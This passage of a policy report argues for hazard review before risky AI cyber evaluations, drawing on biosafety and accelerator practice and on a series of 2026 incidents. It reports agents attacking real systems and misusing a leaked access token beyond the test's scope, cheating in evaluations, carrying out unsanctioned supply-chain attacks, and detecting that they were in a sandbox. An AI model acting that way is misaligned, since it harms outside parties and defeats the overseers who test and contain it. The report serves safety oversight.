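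The people harmed by the errors should also have some say. Wildavsky's argument is strongest when a person takes a risk, gets hurt a little and does better next time. It is weaker in Janet Parker's case because she was not running the experiments.

### Waiting for evidence about AI

A similar argument about AI began well before the incidents of 2026. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models, and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had pointed out that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from such models. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued the same year that if policymakers want "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to estimates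 of the risk from very advanced AI because there were no past data to calibrate them.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard makes the evidence harder to get. They gave several reasons to expect the existing evidence to be skewed:

- Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report explaining why.
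- Researchers study what is easy to measure, and many effects on society are not.
- A good record can precede a disaster. *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times.
- Much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from academics with ties to them.

They also compared calls for more evidence to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' tactics for delaying regulation, and criticised five of Bommasani's co-authors for not disclosing their links to companies. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. The comparison with tobacco is also weaker than it looks, because by the 1960s there was already substantial evidence that smoking killed people, whereas in 2024 there was no comparable evidence that an AI model had caused mass casualties.

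More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, much as food regulations ban certain ingredients. Process rules limit how developers do it, for instance by requiring them to document or report their work, much as food makers must print nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues think a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the evidence needed to decide on substantive rules.

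The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and colleagues asked for a high standard of evidence only for highly committal policies. They too called for incident reporting and evaluations, but did not specify what regulators should do. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether to compel companies to produce the information.

The events of July 2026 support the case for compulsion on that point. They gave both sides evidence that had not existed in 2024, but the evidence emerged haphazardly. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had announced an accident, and it found the January incident because METR had asked for transcripts. If OpenAI's agents had not got into Hugging Face, the record of Anthropic's April break-in might still be unread in the company's logs, and a policymaker asking for evidence of the danger would have been told, in good faith,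 that there was none.

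## Pre-test hazard review for AI evaluations

When AISI reported its July incident, it promised to make three changes before resuming its highest-risk cyber tests. It would control internet access more tightly, monitor tests while they ran, and reconsider how it designed the tests and their environments. AISI announced on 1 October that it had made all three changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security.

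Live monitoring starts after somebody has decided to run the evaluation, so it is not hazard review. It might have cut the July incident from three days to about an hour, which would have been a large improvement, but the agents would still have spent that hour acting against strangers.

The automated checks that AISI now makes before each run are closer to an accelerator's readiness review, since they compare the actual setup with the intended one. Such a check could catch a problem like the faulty connection in Irregular's tests. It would not have helped with AISI's own July test, because staff had connected the agents to the internet on purpose.

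The new rule on internet access comes closest to hazard review, because staff must justify a hazardous condition before they get it. If someone outside the test team can refuse the request, the rule gives AISI a real hazard review, though only for that one hazard. If the team approves its own requests, the rule mainly produces a written record, which still has some value because a dated decision is easier to revisit than an unrecorded habit.

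The AI Security Institute (AISI) kept testing new models during the pause. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists a 28 September finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target will later install. Mythos 5 had pursued one outside the simulation in July. The September result is a good reason to review each new model separately, even when an earlier model from the same company has been approved.

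### Promises from industry, guidance from Australia

OpenAI promised on 4 August to review how it deals with outside testers. The review would cover how to identify higher-risk tests, agree on their scope, and assess requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. OpenAI would also set expectations for isolation, passwords, monitoring and when to stop a test, and clarify whom to tell when something goes wrong.

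If OpenAI does all this, it will be reviewing the hazards of other people's tests. That makes some sense, since OpenAI knows its models better than any outsider. But the company's worst decision in July was to restart its own tests too early. The August list covers stopping tests but not who may restart them. At an American accelerator, DOE has to approve the restart after a shutdown it ordered. A comparable rule for AI tests would keep the decision away from the people waiting for the results.

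In the same announcement, OpenAI said it planned to contribute to a white paper by Irregular on containment and how to run cyber tests safely. It also said it would bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers within weeks to work on shared practices. The companies that had the accidents would therefore have a large part in writing the standard. They know the most about what went wrong, as the geneticists did at Asilomar. But they would also have to follow the standard, which may make them reluctant to include expensive requirements.

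In November, the Australian Signals Directorate published guidance mainly for the senior leaders who authorise cyber tests of AI. It advises them to start with threat modelling, which means working out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on the model's built-in safeguards.

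That warning applies to AISI's July test, in which staff had turned off the filters and the instructions did not cover the open internet. Threat modelling is another name for hazard review. The Australian guidance is voluntary, and an organisation can follow it without anyone outside looking at the test.

### Standards for models and standards for tests

Two days before AISI's test began, ten AI institutes announced that they had finished their first joint guidance on evaluation. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes their network, which was founded in 2024 and whose members include Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The institutes had met in Seoul to compare tools and discuss the difficulties of evaluating agents. AISI belonged to the network and still had its incident that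 week, so good evaluation methods are evidently not enough to make an evaluation safe.

AISI's agenda of 12 October is broader. In September, the Prime Minister had told the United Nations that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. AISI now wants to work out best practice with developers, which could later inform formal technical standards. It argues that progress has outpaced several risk-management practices, especially because risks now appear during development. A standard based on this view would have to cover tests run before release. But AISI is offering advice, as did DPAG, the British group that approved the Birmingham smallpox laboratory.

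*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from November, makes a more ambitious American proposal. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI within six months, based on biosafety levels and DOE's categories for nuclear hazards, and match safeguards to each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would check them against real incidents. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to facilities and models, much as bank examiners do, and would review safeguards while a model was still being built.

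DOE can categorise a nuclear facility before it opens, largely from the amount of radioactive material it will hold. Nobody can categorise a new AI model this way. Under the proposal, tests would determine the model's level, so the level would come too late to set the precautions for those tests. Anthropic's AI safety levels have the same gap.

An evaluator could treat an untested model as at least as dangerous as the most dangerous one tested so far, then relax the precautions if the results showed otherwise. NIH's draft policy is similarly cautious about microbes with no established containment level.

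A model's level is also a poor guide to the risk of a particular test. Even a very capable model poses little risk when it answers exam questions about hacking, but testing the same model with open internet access and no filters is riskier. Laboratories already misuse biosafety levels by looking up only the microbe, and an AI scale that grades only models would encourage the same shortcut.

I think the embedded examiners are the more useful half of the proposal. They would be on the premises while tests were running and, unlike the Birmingham inspector, would not have to rely on a company's description of its own work. But the framework directs them to a model's safeguards and its protection from theft and misuse, so someone would have to add the tests themselves to their job.

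Congress is considering bills that would make such tests more common. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Each approval would depend on testing a model whose abilities were unknown, probably against a deadline. Another, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If that liability covered actions during tests, developers would have a financial reason to ask how outside evaluators planned to contain their models.

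The White House has moved faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues also report that its SI Force gave the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor who examines last quarter's tests is reviewing them after the fact, but could easily ask to see the written judgement made before each risky test and record any missing judgement as a finding.

Older review bodies already cover some AI evaluations. If an American university with NIH funding tested whether a chatbot helps novices work with genetically modified microbes, its institutional biosafety committee would have to review the work with microbes, and an ethics board would review the novices' participation. Neither would have reason to review an evaluation with no laboratory work or volunteers. In October the AI Security Institute reported such an evaluation, which tested whether coding agents could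 rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. Cyber tests also fall outside both bodies' review, although agents with internet access can reach people who never volunteered.

### AISI's July test, reviewed on paper

A real test makes it easier to judge what a review could have done. The following hypothetical review, written for this report, borrows its steps from biology and accelerators. In it, reviewers meet on Friday 24 July 2026, the day before AISI's test began, and may use only what somebody knew by then.

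Reviewers cannot study every test, so they first need to identify the dangerous ones. The test in this case looked safer than it was. AISI and OpenAI both later called it routine, and its purpose was to compare a new cyber range with an old one. If the form had included a question about whether the test was new or unusual, the team could honestly have answered no, and the test would have passed without further review.

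A form with questions about the test's conditions would have stopped it. The agents could run programs and reach the live internet, their filters were off, nobody would be watching, and the group included some of the most capable models. Any two of these conditions should have been enough to send the test to a full review.

**Hazard questions.** The reviewers then go through a short list, in the spirit of a what-if analysis:

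| Question | What people knew on 24 July | Likely condition |
|---|---|---|
| Whom could the agents affect who has not agreed to take part? | Anyone on the internet | Limit access, or state exactly what agents may do with it |
| What might an agent do if it gets stuck? | Three days earlier, AISI had reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations | Have a person attempt the task first, under the same written instructions |
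| Could one run affect another? | All the agents would share the public internet | Run small batches and look for leftovers in between |
| Who would notice a problem, and how soon? | Nobody planned to watch live | No run without an observer |
| Has anything gone wrong elsewhere? | OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July | Ask each developer about its own model |

The first question would almost certainly have exposed the main hazard, because anyone who had written "anyone on the internet" on the form would have found it hard to leave the next box empty.

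The second might have caught the mistake in the instructions that made the task look impossible in some runs. A person who tried the task with those instructions could have run into the same contradiction, which a reviewer who only read them could easily have missed.

The third question is harder to answer well. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another company's agent had left in public view and used it to look for a way into the range. Few reviewers would have predicted that, but reviewers might still have asked for small batches because the agents shared a network. That precaution works even if no one foresees the token.

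An outside reviewer, from another team or from the National Cyber Security Centre, would have had no stake in finishing the comparison. They would probably have asked why the agents needed access to the whole internet when the stated reason was to let them download tools.

The most useful outsider to consult, however, would have been someone at Anthropic. By 24 July the company knew from its own records that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, and AISI was about to run the same model 43 times with nobody watching. A telephone call to Anthropic could have stopped the test if the company had been willing to talk. It might not have been, since it did not try to notify the affected organisations until 27 July. A review body can ask a developer about such incidents, but it needs an advance agreement to be sure of an answer.

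Naming someone with the authority to stop the test would have changed little by itself. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alarm, so they evidently had the power to stop, and the delay came from finding out that they needed to.

The test began on a Saturday, so a reviewer might have done more good by asking who would be on call that weekend than by asking who had the authority. The hazard unfolded slowly enough for a person to step in, unlike a criticality burst at Los Alamos, so it would have been useful to have an observer with clear grounds for stopping the test.

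Reviewers could also have insisted on a supervised pilot. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one such run in a pilot of ten is

1 − (34/43)¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

So ten supervised runs, about 8% of the whole test, would probably have revealed the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in only 1 of its 35 runs, and by the same calculation a pilot of ten runs would have had a 25% chance of catching it. A 90% chance would have taken about 80 runs, more than twice as many as AISI ran with that model. A ten-run pilot is therefore likely to find misbehaviour only if it is common. The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, but later agents used what earlier ones had left behind, so the first ten runs may have been milder than the rest.

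**Re-review for each stronger model.** This step would probably have helped the most, because it would have taken effect months earlier. If AISI's approval of open internet access had lapsed whenever a model beat the previous best result on a cyber range, it would have lapsed in May at the latest, with Mythos Preview. AISI had also reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was speeding up. At that pace, a fixed one-year approval would have been far too long.

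Capability is an imperfect trigger for reopening a hazard review, because a more capable model can be better behaved and a less capable one worse. AISI's September result on GPT-6 Astra concerned how often the model attacked, which a capability score does not measure. A sensible rule would reopen the review after a jump in capability or after any new evidence of bad behaviour, including evidence from another evaluator.

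The obvious weakness of this exercise is that whoever wrote the questions already knew what had gone wrong. Someone writing the list in July without that knowledge might have focused on agents breaking out of the sandbox, which AISI had studied in March with a special benchmark, and overlooked agents misusing access that staff had given them. The same conditions would also have slowed harmless tests, since five of the seven models had no incidents in their 44 runs. A fair trial would have reviewers apply the questions to a year of past tests, most of them uneventful, without knowing which ones had gone wrong.

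### Delay, and tests that reveal too little

A review committee that met once a month would be too slow for developers who want results within days, and they would find an evaluator without such a committee. Delay can also cause harm if the developer releases the model without waiting for the results.

Accelerator laboratories avoid much the same problem by working within approved limits. An AI review body could similarly approve a type of test under set conditions for access, tools and supervision, and review it again only when someone wanted to go beyond those conditions or a stronger model arrived. Most tests could then proceed without waiting for a review. Tests with live networks and disabled safeguards would still have to wait, but a few days' delay seems worthwhile for those. AISI ended up pausing its highest-risk work for about two months, much longer than a review would have delayed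 it.

This answer works less well for the newest models, which developers most want tested quickly but which would always need a new review under a re-review rule. I don't see a way to remove that conflict, but developers could reduce it by telling evaluators about a model weeks before it arrives, so that reviewers could settle everything except the final conditions.

A cautious test may also make a dangerous model look harmless. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing changed the measured ability of agents and even how fast the field appeared to be advancing. Work with Irregular supported the same conclusion. But long runs are the hazardous ones, since agents in Irregular's tests usually overstepped after hundreds of steps.

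Evaluators can often keep a test realistic without involving outsiders, for instance by giving agents copies of the tools and sites they are likely to use. GPT-5.6 Sol did not need its two unsanctioned actions in July to complete the task, so preventing them would not have hidden its ability to solve the range. If a test requires the live internet, reviewers can allow it for a few supervised runs and use the copies for the rest. Comparing the two sets of runs would show how much the restriction affects the results.

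Sandboxed tests still have a real drawback, because evaluators also want to learn how models behave when they believe the stakes are real, and agents are getting better at working out where they are. In April AISI reported that an agent called OpenClaw, running inside a sandbox, had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite countermeasures. If a model can tell that its surroundings are fake, its good behaviour there proves little. Review cannot solve this, but it can at least make evaluators explain why a test on real systems would be worth the risk to their owners.

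### Small evaluators and their access to models

Unlike a large company, an independent group of fifteen cannot spare three people to review a test, and everyone in the group may have helped design it. If review became compulsory, some small evaluators might give up cyber work and leave it to the developers and governments, which would reduce outside scrutiny.

Biology offers a partial remedy. American institutions without their own biosafety committee can use one run by another organization, and small companies do. AI evaluators could likewise share a review body, and perhaps a secure testing site, instead of each building their own. Developers are the natural candidates to pay for this because they need the results, but a review body funded by their fees would have the same conflict of interest as the evaluators.

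A shortage of reviewers may limit pre-test review more than a shortage of money. If METR, which already investigates incidents, also reviewed tests beforehand, it might have to investigate its own approval, as members of DPAG did after Birmingham. Security specialists with no background in AI could do much of the reviewing, since the most useful questions about the July test concerned networks, supervision and weekends.

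Even a well-funded evaluator needs access to other organisations' models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. That goodwill looked fragile this autumn. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI might not get to test the two companies' new models and that Anthropic had declined twice within a month. According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), the Trump administration had asked developers not to give AISI models before release, but dropped the request by 11 October.

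An evaluator in this position may start to approve tests it has doubts about, because a developer can go elsewhere if the reviewers demand another week or ask for its incident records. WHO let the smallpox work at Birmingham continue despite its inspectors' doubts, even though nobody was threatening to shut the inspectors out.

A proper hazard review might also make it easier for evaluators to get models. After July, a developer has good reason not to hand a powerful model to an evaluator with careless containment, and OpenAI's promised review suggests that it recognizes this. But a developer could use safety as a pretext to block an embarrassing test. It would be reasonable to let the developer object to how an evaluator contains its model, but not to what the evaluator tries to find out, and to have the shared review body settle disputes. Only a law could guarantee access, and the American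 bills would give it to a government regulator, so British evaluators would still have to ask developers for it.

### Can an approval make things worse?

People may scrutinize an approved test less than an unapproved one. DPAG's approval may have done harm at Birmingham, because without it the laboratory might have worried more about its missing airlock. An AI evaluator with a signed approval form could likewise stop looking for hazards.

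I think this is the most serious of the objections, because every reply to it takes effort. Approvals can expire, but someone has to do the next review properly. Reviewers can watch a test and read its transcripts instead of relying on the plan. They can also write down what they did not check. If an approval for the July test had noted that the task was untried with the final instructions, someone might have tried it.

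Publishing the approvals would also help, as it did with the Brookhaven safety report. Some details of a cyber test, such as unfixed flaws, have to stay private, but there is usually no need to withhold the test's conditions, the names of those who approved it or the number of runs that broke the rules.

It would also help to count the changes reviewers make. If they approve two hundred tests in a year and change none, either the evaluators design tests very well or the reviewers aren't reading the forms. Including a few tests with known faults, without telling the reviewers, would show whether they catch problems.
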